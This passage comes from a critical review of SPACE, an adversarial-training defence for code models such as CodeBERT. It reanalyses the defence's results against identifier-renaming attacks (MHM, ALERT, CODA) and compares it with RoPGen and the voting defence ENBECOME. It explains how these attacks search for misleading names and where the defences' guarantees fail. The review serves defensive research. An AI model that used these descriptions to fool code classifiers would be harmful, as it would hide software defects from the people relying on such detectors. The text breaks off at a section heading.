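| Questions about Python (BLEU) | CodeBERT | 34.86 | 36.15 | 36.47 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 35.95 | 36.57 | 37.03 |
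| Questions about Java (BLEU) | CodeBERT | 32.40 | 33.03 | 33.49 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 33.22 | 33.84 | 34.11 |

On defect detection, SPACE adds 3.93 points to CodeBERT and 2.06 to GraphCodeBERT. (The paper's text gives 1.96 for GraphCodeBERT, which doesn't match its table.) GraphCodeBERT starts two points ahead, but with SPACE the two models are practically level.

The code-search gains are smaller but cover all six languages, from 0.4 points for GraphCodeBERT on Go to 1.8 on Ruby. GraphCodeBERT's more elaborate pre-training puts it 2.0 points above CodeBERT, and SPACE raises CodeBERT's score by nearly half that much during fine-tuning alone. Plain embedding training adds only 0.2 points on average and slightly lowers both models' scores on PHP.

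In question answering, by contrast, SPACE's special rules contribute little. For CodeBERT on Python, plain embedding training supplies 1.29 of the 1.61 BLEU points gained, or 80%. In the other three cases it supplies between 57% and 70% of the gain. The gains are also small compared with the gap between the models and human performance. In *CodeQA* (2021), which introduced the dataset, an experienced programmer answered 100 of the Python test questions and scored 55.96 in BLEU, while CodeBERT scored 34.78 on the same questions. The programmer's answers matched the reference word for word on 32% of those questions. On the full Python test set, CodeBERT's answers do so 4.93% of the time after ordinary training and 6.14% with SPACE.

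### Most ALERT attacks still succeed

Li and colleagues attacked only one model, GraphCodeBERT trained for defect detection. They used MHM, ALERT and a weaker version of ALERT that stops after a greedy search, which picks a new name for one variable at a time. The full version then uses a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate promising sets of names. They also trained three models as controls, one on rewritten copies of the training programs and two with random perturbations instead of gradient-chosen ones.

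| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR, MHM | ASR, greedy ALERT | ASR, ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.06 | 55.17 | 71.89 | 76.95 |
| Rewritten copies | 63.47 | 56.24 | 69.91 | 75.91 |
| Random, all tokens | 64.41 | 54.89 | 70.69 | 74.75 |
| Gradient, all tokens (plain) | 64.45 | 52.36 | 69.34 | 73.53 |
| Random, SPACE's rules | 65.08 | 50.27 | 65.81 | 69.54 |
| Gradient, SPACE's rules (SPACE) | 66.12 | 44.32 | 61.01 | 65.89 |

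SPACE lowers the success rate of ALERT by 11.06 points and that of MHM by 10.85. This is a considerable improvement, but ALERT still succeeds on about two thirds of the functions that the model classified correctly, so the abstract's phrase "stay robust" somewhat overstates the result.

Accuracy and attack success can be combined into one number, the share of all test functions that the model classifies correctly even after the attack. Li and colleagues divide by all correctly classified functions, so the share that survives is

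$$\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{ASR}).$$

For ALERT, this gives 64.06% × 0.2305 = 14.8% with ordinary training and 66.12% × 0.3411 = 22.6% with SPACE. For MHM, the share rises from 28.7% to 36.8%. Against either attack, SPACE protects about eight more functions in every hundred, almost entirely because the attacks succeed less often.

The success rates reported for MHM and ALERT against the undefended model are identical, to two decimal places, to those that ALERT's developers had published for their own GraphCodeBERT. The figures for the greedy attack differ only by two swapped digits, 71.89 and 71.98. Li and colleagues therefore probably copied the row instead of attacking their own undefended model, so comparisons with it would mix two groups' training runs and possibly two ways of counting successes. This doesn't affect comparisons among the five models they trained themselves,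 where SPACE is 7.64 points better than plain embedding training under ALERT. The baseline is also unlikely to be far off, because the model trained on rewritten copies comes within about two points of it on all three attacks.

### Test sets of rewritten programs

MHM and ALERT need the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its answers, so Li and colleagues couldn't use them on code search or question answering. For those tasks, they instead tested the models on programs rewritten in advance.

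One such test set, which already existed for Python code search, renames each function's arguments to `arg_0`, `arg_1` and so on. On this set, SPACE raises CodeBERT's MRR from 27.2 to 32.6 and GraphCodeBERT's from 35.2 to 41.3, while plain embedding training reaches 28.3 and 37.8. These scores are calculated differently from the clean ones, so the gap between CodeBERT's clean Python score of 67.2 and its 27.2 here does not measure the damage from renaming.

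Li and colleagues also built their own rewritten test sets for both tasks, using the three transformations they considered most effective in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments. They mention only one of the three, identifier renaming. The transformations that Ramakrishnan and colleagues count among the most effective include adding dead code, print statements and `try`/`catch` blocks, none of which involves renaming.

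Li and colleagues probably used the ranking for code2seq, one of the two models in those experiments. With gradient-chosen names, code2seq's F1 fell most when the transformation inserted a print statement (10.2 points), wrapped the function in a `try`/`catch` block (7.8) or renamed a parameter (4.7). If this guess is right, two of the three transformations insert code, which SPACE's perturbations can't represent, and the results would be more impressive than if the test were mostly renaming. Li and colleagues do not give separate results for each transformation.

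On average over the six languages, the rewriting lowers CodeBERT's MRR by 5.5 points after ordinary training, 4.8 after plain embedding training and 1.9 after SPACE. For GraphCodeBERT, the drops are 6.6, 4.4 and 2.1. Several of the drops printed for individual languages are wrong, however. Subtracting the scores on rewritten programs from the clean scores gives different values for GraphCodeBERT with SPACE in four of the six languages:

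| GraphCodeBERT | Ruby | JavaScript | Go | Python | Java | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, drop in MRR | 7.1 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Plain, drop | 5.4 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| SPACE, drop as printed | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| SPACE, drop recomputed | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Three of the correct values appear one column too far to the right, which looks like a copying error. The printed average of 2.1 agrees with the recomputed values, so the main result stands. SPACE leaves drops of between 0.9 and 2.9 points in all six languages, but the printed row wrongly suggests that it gives no protection on Go beyond plain embedding training, and an exceptional amount on Python.

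The paper also understates the effect of plain embedding training. It says this training typically reduces the drop by less than 0.5 points, but its scores show a reduction that small in only two of twelve cases. For GraphCodeBERT, plain embedding training removes 2.2 points of the average drop, a third of the total.

In question answering, Li and colleagues report results on rewritten programs only for GraphCodeBERT. Its BLEU score on Python falls by 3.55 points after ordinary training, 3.25 after plain embedding training and 2.12 after SPACE. On Java, the drops are 3.10, 2.63 and 1.25. SPACE's rules matter more on rewritten programs than they did on clean questions. The rewrites do not target a particular model, so a good score shows resistance to ordinary variation in code but not to an attacker who searches for a weakness.

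### The rules matter more than the gradient

Unlike random noise on the embeddings, SPACE follows the gradient and perturbs only identifiers, with the same perturbation at every occurrence of an identifier. The control models show roughly how much each difference contributes. Relative to ordinary training, gradient perturbations on all tokens lower ALERT's success rate by 3.42 points, random perturbations restricted to identifiers in the same way lower it by 7.41, and SPACE, which combines both, lowers it by 11.06.

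It would be tempting to add 3.42 to 7.41, get 10.83 and conclude that the effects are independent. But both figures also include whatever the model gains from averaging three slightly perturbed passes per update, which all four kinds of perturbation have in common. Random noise on all tokens is the better starting point, because it has neither the gradient nor the rules:

| Change | Reduction in ALERT's success rate |
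|---|---|
| Add the gradient, all tokens free | 1.22 |
| Add the gradient, under SPACE's rules | 3.65 |
| Add the rules, random perturbations | 5.21 |
| Add the rules, gradient perturbations | 7.64 |

Adding the rules helps more than adding the gradient, whichever is added first, and each helps more when the other is present. This makes sense if the threat is ordinary renaming attacks, because a gradient that can perturb brackets and keywords produces some changes that no renaming can. Random perturbations under SPACE's rules also protect surprisingly well. Averaging three passes can't be the main reason, because training with random noise on all tokens also averages three passes but lowers MHM's success rate by only 0.28 points.

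The size of the perturbations may be part of the reason, and the experiments don't control for it. Li and colleagues list a single step length for defect detection. If they also used it for plain embedding training, SPACE's total perturbation was much larger, because SPACE moves every occurrence of every identifier by a full step. For a program with five identifiers that each occur four times, it would be about 4.5 times as long after one step. Larger perturbations usually gave more protection in experiments on text, so they could explain some of the apparent effect of the rules. A fair test would match the total lengths or tune the step length separately for each method.

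The clean accuracies allow the same comparison for both models:

| Change in clean accuracy on defect detection | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten copies | +1.17 | −0.59 |
| Random, all tokens | +1.94 | +0.35 |
| Random, SPACE's rules | +2.49 | +1.02 |
| Gradient, all tokens (plain) | +2.77 | +0.39 |
| Gradient, SPACE's rules (SPACE) | +3.93 | +2.06 |

Random noise on every token yields half of SPACE's gain for CodeBERT and a sixth for GraphCodeBERT, where the gradient alone adds almost nothing more. Many of these differences are under one point, too small to interpret with confidence.

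### Could the gains be chance?

With 2,700 test functions and an accuracy of about 62%, the standard error of one accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{2700}}\approx0.93\text{ points}.$$

If the two accuracies came from separate test sets, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.3 points. CodeBERT's gain would then be 3.0 standard errors and GraphCodeBERT's 1.6, which is below the usual threshold of about 2. But both models answer the same questions, so the functions on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. For a shared test set, the formula is

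$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy and $d$ the share of functions that exactly one of the two models gets right.

Li and colleagues don't report $d$, but other experiments on the same dataset give an idea of its size. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) trained each of a range of models three times with different random seeds. On average, 34.9% of the test functions received different answers depending on the seed. When three yes-or-no answers aren't unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree, so two runs disagree on about 23% of the functions on average. With $d=0.23$, the standard error is again about 0.93 points, which gives a 95% interval of 2.1 to 5.7 points for CodeBERT's gain and 0.2 to 3.9 for GraphCodeBERT's.

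These intervals cover only random variation in which functions are in the test set. They don't cover variation between training runs, which may well be larger. Li and colleagues trained each model once, all with the same seed, because of limited computing resources. Sharing a seed gives the models the same random starting conditions, but their weights diverge as soon as the training methods differ.

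In *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, the standard deviation of F1 between seeds averaged 2.9 points. If accuracy varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.9 × √2 = 4.1 points, and neither of SPACE's gains could be distinguished from random variation. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because graph networks had the most variable predictions and F1 can change substantially when a model merely flags more functions. Still, one run per method isn't enough to establish a gain of two points. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the standard error of the difference due to training variation would fall to about 0.6 points.

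The source of the baselines adds to the uncertainty. CodeBERT's 62.08 is the same figure that *Addressing Leakage in Self-Supervised Contextualized Code Retrieval* (2022) lists among published results. In the ALERT experiments, CodeBERT reached 63.76 with longer inputs, up to the 512 sub-words that Li and colleagues also used. Measured from 63.76, SPACE's gain is 2.25 points instead of 3.93, and some of the gain from "random noise" may come from the input length. However, Han and colleagues' undefended CodeBERT was right on 61.86% of its test functions, which is close to the lower baseline. GraphCodeBERT's baseline of 64.06 is higher than the 63.21 in the 2022 list, so its smaller gain is probably more reliable than CodeBERT's.

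The other tasks follow the same pattern. All the code-search baselines match those in *GraphCodeBERT* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, and CodeBERT's ten question-answering scores match those in *CodeQA*. Reusing published results is common and saves computation, but differences in software or training settings can then be mistaken for an effect of SPACE.

The consistency of the effect is the best evidence that it is real. SPACE beats plain embedding training on clean data in all 18 combinations of model and test set: two for defect detection, twelve for code search and four for question answering. Li and colleagues presumably ran both methods with the same code, so copied baselines don't affect this comparison. The 18 results share models and training choices, so they aren't fully independent, but if each were an independent coin toss, the probability of 18 wins would be 1 in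 262,144.

The code-search test is also much larger, with 52,561 queries in total. A reciprocal rank lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and the standard error of the six-language average can't exceed 0.32 points. Even if the errors were independent, the gains of 0.9 and 1.1 would be at least two standard errors of the difference, ignoring random variation between training runs. Measurements by other groups, covered in the next two sections, are a better check than any calculation from a single set of runs.

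### What the defect labels measure

Li and colleagues' defect dataset appears to be Devign, a set of C functions, although they call it Defects4J, the name of a well-known collection of Java bugs. They cite the paper that introduced Devign, and their description fits it. Their appendix lists four projects (the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg), but they almost certainly used the version in *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a widely used collection of benchmarks, which includes only QEMU and FFmpeg. That version has 27,318 functions, split at random into 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing, which matches the roughly 21,000, 2,700 and 2,700 functions that Li and colleagues report.

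Researchers disagree about the quality of the labels in the Devign dataset. *Investigating Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2024) considers them high-quality because security experts spent around 600 hours on them. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024) leaves the dataset out because of doubts about the labels. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi checked a sample by hand and found 20% of it mislabelled, and Risse and Böhme found 50% of theirs mislabelled, according to the survey *Direction for Detection* (2024).

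In the more pessimistic check, described in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), only 47 of 100 functions that Devign labels vulnerable contained a vulnerability. The paper attributes the gap between this 53% error rate and the earlier 20% to the earlier sample including functions labelled secure, whose labels are more often correct. This seems to be mistaken, because *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding* (2023) describes the earlier sample as 70 functions labelled vulnerable, and *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), which reports that check, confirms that it included none labelled non-vulnerable. Chance doesn't explain the gap either, since the 95% intervals for the error rate are roughly 11% to 29% for the earlier sample and 43% to 63% for the other. The two groups of researchers probably applied different standards for what counts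 as a vulnerability.

Devign has frequent label errors despite expert labelling because the experts judged whole commits, which are sets of changes to a project, and the functions inherited the commits' labels. Devign's creators had selected the commits by searching their messages for security-related words. A commit that fixes a vulnerability may also change functions that were never vulnerable. Among the 50 false labels that *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* sorts by cause, 27 came from the selection of commits, 19 from structural changes and 4 from other unrelated changes. The doubtful label on `av_fft_init`, the FFmpeg function that supposedly contains a dangling pointer, is therefore not unusual.

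Roughly half of Devign's functions are labeled "vulnerable". If 20% to 53% of those labels are wrong and all the others are right, then roughly 10% to 26% of all labels are wrong, and a perfect detector would score only about 74% to 90%. Some of the "non-vulnerable" labels may also be wrong, since none of these checks looked for undiscovered vulnerabilities in those functions.

How this affects SPACE's gain depends on the kind of error. Suppose a share $q$ of the labels is wrong at random, and a model's true accuracy is $a$. Its measured accuracy is then

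$$a(1-q)+(1-a)q=q+(1-2q)\,a .$$

With $q=0.2$, each point of true improvement raises the measured score by only 0.6 points. A measured rise from 62% to 66% would be a true rise from 70% to nearly 77%, so SPACE's true improvement would be larger than the measured one.

But Devign's labelling errors aren't random, and a model can learn to reproduce them. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* took models trained on Devign and tested them on the hand-checked functions. All of these functions had originally been labelled vulnerable, so every warning counted as correct under those labels. Under the corrected labels, precision fell by 29% because that share of the warnings concerned functions that were not vulnerable. If SPACE makes a model better at learning how Devign assigns labels, part of its gain could come from reproducing more of these errors. Hand-checked test labels would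 show whether it does. Even a few hundred would be informative if they came from the functions on which the models with and without SPACE disagree.

### Why might clean accuracy rise?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images, so the rise on code needs an explanation. Li and colleagues tested whether it comes only from showing the model more versions of each program. They tripled the number of training examples by rewriting the programs, and averaged the gradients over three examples at a time, as SPACE does over its three passes. This did slightly better than ordinary training for CodeBERT and slightly worse for GraphCodeBERT.

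They conclude that training on transformed programs can't match SPACE and can even hurt, and say that Ramakrishnan and colleagues observed the same. But Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results are more favourable. Adding randomly transformed programs to the training data lowered clean F1 in two of their eight cases, raised it in five and left it unchanged in one.

Rewritten programs can also work better than they did in Li and colleagues' control. *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding* (2021) combined them with curriculum learning, which presents easier examples first. CodeBERT rose from 67.6 to 69.7 and GraphCodeBERT from 69.1 to 72.0 on what appears, judging by the baselines, to be the Java part of the same code-search data. With SPACE, the two models reach only 68.5 and 70.3 on Java. Much of the gain may come from the curriculum, but the control tested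 only one simple way of using rewritten programs, so it doesn't show the limits of training on rewritten programs in general.

Regularisation is the most natural explanation, though it is untested. Fine-tuning adjusts a very large model on only 21,000 functions, and the model can fit details of these functions that don't carry over to new ones. SPACE approximately adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with each identifier, which should discourage such fits. The control experiment offers some support, since even random noise on all tokens helped both models a little, as it did in Miyato and colleagues' experiment with film reviews. But Li and colleagues report neither training losses nor the slopes, and they don't compare SPACE with ordinary regularisers such as stronger dropout. The penalty also appears to be tiny at their step lengths.

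The clean pass, which makes up a third of each update, may explain why accuracy doesn't fall, but it can't explain why accuracy rises, because ordinary training consists entirely of clean passes and scores lower.

Wrong labels are another possible reason. Nothing in a mislabelled function's behaviour justifies its label, so the model may memorise accidental features instead, including unusual names. Perturbing the names could make this harder. If so, SPACE should help more as the share of wrong labels grows. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding* uses a design that could test this, in which researchers take a dataset they consider free of label errors and change a chosen percentage of the labels at random. Li and colleagues did not run such an experiment. Devign's label errors can't fully explain SPACE's benefits, because SPACE also helped on code search and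 question answering, which don't use Devign's labels.

The model might also learn to rely less on names and more on what the code does. The random split makes the result harder to interpret, because functions from QEMU and FFmpeg appear in both the training and test sets, so each project's naming habits remain useful clues at test time. A model that ignored these clues might be expected to lose accuracy, yet SPACE improved it. Training on one project and testing on the other would show whether weaker reliance on names explains the gain, and whether the gain holds on unfamiliar code.

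## Can it replace training on transformed programs?

On current evidence, SPACE can only partly replace training on transformed programs. In the most direct comparison so far, CodeBERT resisted attacks better after training on transformed programs with RoPGen than after training with SPACE, but RoPGen took 33 to 63 times as long. Neither method was clearly better on clean accuracy. Han and colleagues ran these tests in 2026 to compare both methods with their own defence, ENBECOME, which doesn't retrain the model.

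### SPACE and RoPGen on the same model

Han and colleagues tested CodeBERT on defect detection and clone detection, with each defence and without any, under the attacks MHM, ALERT and CODA. All figures are percentages:

| | Undefended | SPACE | RoPGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect detection:** clean accuracy | 61.86 | 64.23 | 63.40 |
| ASR, MHM | 36.12 | 23.40 | 20.50 |
| ASR, ALERT | 46.80 | 29.85 | 21.47 |
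| ASR, CODA | 44.39 | 28.64 | 23.34 |
| Average ASR | 42.43 | 27.29 | 21.77 |
| **Clone detection:** clean accuracy | 96.72 | 97.05 | 97.30 |
| ASR, MHM | 8.71 | 5.76 | 2.19 |
| ASR, ALERT | 17.73 | 10.64 | 3.92 |
| ASR, CODA | 38.10 | 21.03 | 10.51 |
| Average ASR | 21.51 | 12.47 | 5.54 |

The paper gives RoPGen's average on clone detection as 3.52, but the three entries average 5.54. RoPGen does better than SPACE with either average, and it has the lower attack success rate in all six individual comparisons.

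The gap looks smaller when measured by the share of programs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. Assuming the success rates exclude programs that the model already got wrong, this share on defect detection averages 35.6% for undefended CodeBERT, 46.7% with SPACE and 49.6% with RoPGen, so SPACE achieves about 79% of RoPGen's improvement. On clone detection the shares are 75.9%, 84.9% and 91.9%, and SPACE achieves only 56% of the improvement.

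SPACE's lead of 0.83 points in clean accuracy on defect detection is about 23 functions on the full test set of 2,732. That is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. RoPGen's lead of 0.25 points on clone detection is even smaller.

The clean figures are more useful as an independent check on SPACE. Li and colleagues reported that it raised CodeBERT's accuracy on defect detection by 3.93 points, and Han and colleagues measured a gain of 2.37 points from almost the same baseline. This supports the claim that SPACE improves accuracy, though by less than first reported. SPACE also slightly improved clone detection, which Li and colleagues hadn't tested.

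Han and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method, ENBECOME, beats both rivals, and may have tuned the rivals less carefully. They had no obvious reason to favour RoPGen over SPACE, so their ranking of those two is more trustworthy than their comparison of either with ENBECOME. They report keeping the original training settings for both. But RoPGen's settings come from authorship attribution, where imitating another programmer's style has a clear purpose, and may not be the best for finding defects.

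It is also unclear whether the attacks searched for new adversarial examples against each defended model. Han and colleagues define the success rate over a set of adversarial examples, one for each original program. If the attacks found these examples by searching only against undefended CodeBERT, the results would measure how well old examples work against a defended model, and every defence would look stronger than it is. The size of SPACE's effect may be a sign of this. It lowers ALERT's success rate by 36% here, compared with 14% in Li and colleagues' experiments, though theirs used GraphCodeBERT.

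### Attacks that also change the structure

SPACE lowers CODA's success rate on defect detection by 35%, almost the same reduction as for ALERT, even though CODA changes a program's structure as well as its names and ALERT only renames variables. On clone detection, SPACE does slightly better against CODA than against ALERT.

The likely reason is that CODA depends mostly on names. When Tian and colleagues switched off parts of the attack, they got these average success rates against CodeBERT on five tasks:

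| Version of CODA | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Renaming and structural changes | 73.04% |
| Renaming only | 62.73% |
| Structural changes only | 35.14% |

A model that resists renaming will therefore resist much of CODA too. The version without renaming would test SPACE's weakness much better, but Han and colleagues don't report results for it.

RoPGen has an advantage here because its training programs contain some of the same rewrites, such as `for` loops that become `while` loops and different ways of adding one to a variable. On clone detection, it lowers CODA's success rate by 72%, compared with 45% for SPACE. But the shared rewrites can't fully explain RoPGen's lead, because on defect detection its lead over SPACE is largest under ALERT, which doesn't change program structure.

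A defence that covers only names still leaves a serious gap. In *HogVul*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that attacks combining renaming with structural changes had success rates against vulnerability detectors 26.05% higher on average than attacks using only one of the two.

### Where RoPGen's training time goes

Han and colleagues also measured how long each method takes before the model is ready to use:

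| Task | SPACE | RoPGen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2,240 s (37 minutes) | 141,010 s (39 hours) | 63 |
| Clone detection | 10,268 s (2.9 hours) | 342,545 s (95 hours) | 33 |

Much of the time RoPGen takes is probably due to the large number of rewritten programs. *RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 features of coding style, 20 of which apply to C. They include how a programmer forms names, where they declare variables and whether they use `for` or `while` loops. For each training program, RoPGen makes one altered copy per feature.

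RoPGen runs every altered copy through each of its sub-networks. Li, Chen and colleagues used three sub-networks in one experiment. With that number and 20 features, the altered copies alone would require 60 passes per C function in every epoch, while SPACE needs three.

Li, Chen and colleagues found a similar increase in their own experiments. Training one small attribution model took 65.5 seconds without RoPGen and 5,876 seconds with it, about 90 times as long. They consider this practical because developers rarely retrain such a model, and predictions take almost no longer than before. This is reasonable for a defect detector that a company trains once and uses for a year. Training time matters more during development. Trying ten settings would take about 16 days with RoPGen and just over six hours with SPACE.

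These ratios are specific to RoPGen, and other ways of using transformed programs can take more or less time. Searching for harmful rewrites, which RoPGen avoids, took an average of 2,417 seconds per adversarial example in Li, Chen and colleagues' experiments, compared with 1.5 seconds for imitating another author's style. A version of RoPGen that altered only names would need far fewer copies. Comparing that version with SPACE would show how much of RoPGen's advantage remains when the training times are similar.

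RoPGen doesn't reliably improve clean accuracy either. Across four datasets, it raised the accuracy of one attribution model by 2.6 points on average but lowered another's by 6.5. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 67.6%.

### Why rewritten programs did so little in the SPACE paper

In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on rewritten programs lowered ALERT's success rate against GraphCodeBERT by only about one point. RoPGen lowered ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT by about 25 points.

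This is probably because Li and colleagues' control used only simple data augmentation. Neither that control nor RoPGen searches for rewrites that mislead the model, but RoPGen trains on many more copies, varies each style feature in turn and adds the sub-networks.

Tian and colleagues tested a method that does include a search. They split each test set in half, ran CODA on one half, added the resulting programs to the training data and fine-tuned the model. They then tested the new model on programs that ALERT and CODA had generated from the other half and that had misled the original model. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the new model correctly classified 65.67% of the ALERT programs and 73.95% of the CODA programs. Clean accuracy changed by less than one point in every case.

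For CodeBERT, the benefit depended heavily on the task:

| Task | ALERT's programs now classified correctly | CODA's programs now classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 34.44% | 38.82% |
| Clone detection | 75.32% | 89.78% |

This is close to SPACE's 36% reduction in ALERT's success rate on defect detection, and far better than SPACE's 40% on clone detection. RoPGen's advantage over SPACE is also larger on clone detection. The comparison is rough because Tian and colleagues used a fixed set of adversarial programs, and a new search against the fine-tuned model would presumably find others.

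Their clean accuracies may also be slightly inflated. Tian and colleagues measured them on the original test set after fine-tuning the model on rewritten versions of half the programs in that set, with the correct labels.

### The same comparison on film reviews

Altinisik and colleagues compared three kinds of training for BERT on two sets of film reviews. The first adds rewritten reviews to the training data in advance, for example by translating each review into another language and back. The second substitutes words during training to raise the loss, which is the counterpart of discrete adversarial training on code. The third perturbs the embeddings. These are the results for the longer reviews, from IMDB, with success rates averaged over four attacks:

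| Training | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 63.8% | 79 min |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 41.6% | 211 min |
| Word substitution (three methods) | 92.59–92.70% | 49.2–59.5% | 1,494–1,601 min |
| Embedding perturbations (PGD) | 93.80% | 66.2% | 158 min |

As on code, changing the actual input gave more protection than perturbing the embeddings. Word substitution took about ten times as long as embedding perturbations, a smaller gap than RoPGen's. Attacks succeeded least often after training with back-translation, even though it doesn't search for harmful changes, and it took only 53 minutes longer than training with embedding perturbations. Its advantage was much smaller on the shorter reviews, where it lowered the average attack success rate from 62.0% to 56.5%. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that long reviews make it easier to produce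 good, varied rewrites.

Word substitution lowered clean accuracy on text, whereas RoPGen raised CodeBERT's. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that substitutions sometimes change a review's meaning, so the original label no longer fits. In defect detection, renaming doesn't change whether the code has a defect, so renamed code may be better training material than rewritten text.

The other difference is that embedding perturbations gave little or no protection on text. They lowered the average attack success rate by only 1.5 points on the shorter reviews, and raised it on IMDB. But the results on IMDB varied widely between attacks. The success rate of A2T, which uses the gradient to choose which words to replace, fell from 59.5% to 43.0%. The success rate of TextFooler, which finds important words by deleting them and watching how the prediction changes, rose from 80.6% to 94.7%. This may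 be because the training made the gradient a poorer guide to the model's weak points without removing them. That is a reason for caution about SPACE, whose training mainly penalises the slope of the loss. However, SPACE did lower the success rates of MHM and ALERT, neither of which uses gradients.

The size of the perturbations may also matter. Altinisik and colleagues used three steps and limited the perturbation to a length of 0.003. Li, Xu and colleagues got much better protection with 30 steps and no limit. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), they did this to widen FreeLB's narrow search space. It is therefore too early to conclude that embedding perturbations protect text models poorly in general.

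### Voting over renamed copies

ENBECOME, the method Han and colleagues propose, does all its work when the model makes a prediction. For each program, it takes these steps:

1. It randomly selects 90% of the identifiers.
2. It inserts, replaces or deletes random characters in each selected name, with the same change at every occurrence. The name `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`.
3. It repeats this to make 100 copies, runs the unchanged model on each, and returns the most common answer.

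The idea is that a small change to an adversarial name can make the attack fail. CodeBERT may err when a variable is called `mp3`, but not necessarily when it is called `mp` or `mp7`. With 100 copies, the average attack success rate falls to 9.74% on defect detection and 1.33% on clone detection, far below the figures for RoPGen. Using 1,000 copies does not improve the results further.

With ENBECOME, clean accuracy stays about the same or falls slightly. Accuracy on defect detection drops by 0.29 points according to the abstract, but rises by 0.29 in the results, from 61.86% to 62.15%. In a separate test on 1,000 functions, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 62.9%. GraphCodeBERT lost 1.21 points, while ALERT's success rate against it fell from 79.11% to 25.46%. In these experiments, ENBECOME therefore protects models better than SPACE does, but without the same gain in accuracy.

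Whether the attacks searched against the defended model matters especially for this method. An attack such as ALERT stops once it finds a program that the model gets wrong, and that program may be only just across the decision boundary. Random edits can easily move it back. An attacker who searched against the vote itself would look for names whose misspelled versions also mislead the model. That search would be slow, because each vote takes 0.724 seconds. An attack that needs 457 predictions, the average for MHM in the CARROT experiments, would take about five and a half minutes per function.

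### Does the vote come with a guarantee?

Han and colleagues also calculate a certified radius for each program, which is the number of identifiers that an attacker could supposedly rename without changing the vote. They report averages of 1.63 out of 6.55 identifiers for defect detection and 2.39 out of 8.20 for clone detection.

The proof considers copies that hide all but $k$ of a program's $h$ identifiers. Suppose an attacker renames $r$ identifiers. If all of these are hidden, the copy of the attacked program is identical to a copy of the original, so the model must give the same answer. The probability that at least one renamed identifier remains visible is

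$$\beta=1-\frac{\binom{h-r}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}} .$$

With ten identifiers, one of them visible, and one renamed by the attacker, $\beta$ is 0.1. Let $g$ be the share of copies of the original program that the model classifies correctly. Han and colleagues conclude that the attack can lower this share by at most $\beta g$, so the vote remains correct if

$$g-\beta g>0.5 .$$

In practice they estimate $g$ from the 100 copies, using a cautious lower estimate for the first $g$ and an upper estimate for the second. The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which the condition still holds.

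The proof applies to a method that replaces names with a blank token, but Han and colleagues tested ENBECOME, which edits names. An edited `nbits` will usually still differ from an edited `mp3`, in which case the copies are not identical and the model may answer differently.

The bound $\beta g$ is also too small in general, because it treats the model's correctness as independent of which identifiers are visible. The safe bound is $\beta$. Suppose a program has ten identifiers, each copy shows one of them, and the model is correct for six of the ten. Then $g=0.6$, and by the formula, renaming one identifier leaves a share of at least 0.54. But if the attacker renames one of the six helpful identifiers, the share can fall to 0.5, which is no longer a majority.

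The reported radii are therefore not guarantees for ENBECOME, although its low attack success rates don't depend on the proof. Even a correct proof would cover only changes to names. An attacker who renames three variables would exceed the average radius on both tasks.

### The cost of voting

ENBECOME needs no training, but it must make and classify new copies of every program it receives. Han and colleagues count making the copies as preparation, which took 1,328 seconds for 1,000 defect-detection functions. SPACE took longer, at 2,240 seconds, but it needs this time only once. Including the 0.724 seconds per function for the vote, ENBECOME takes about 2.05 seconds per function, while a model trained with SPACE takes 0.015 seconds.

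After about 1,100 functions, ENBECOME has used more time than SPACE, including SPACE's training. After about 69,000, it has also used more time than RoPGen, and that is not many functions for a company that regularly scans a large codebase. A million functions would take ENBECOME almost 24 days on the same hardware, compared with about five hours for SPACE.

ENBECOME has a practical advantage over both training methods because it works without access to the model's weights. If the weights are available, a developer could train the model with SPACE and then apply ENBECOME's voting to it. The trained model should be less sensitive to the random edits, so its predictions on the edited copies might agree more often and fewer copies might be enough. Han and colleagues only tested the two defences separately.

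## What have later embedding methods added?

Two later methods, MARVEL (2024) and EDAT-MLT (2025), also perturb only identifiers. MARVEL starts from random noise and adds a second copy of the model that learns from clean code. Its developers found that it roughly halved attack success rates, but predictions take about four times as long. EDAT-MLT uses similar perturbations to classify vulnerabilities by type and to find the vulnerable lines. Its developers report large gains in accuracy, but they did not test it against attacks.

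### How MARVEL trains two models

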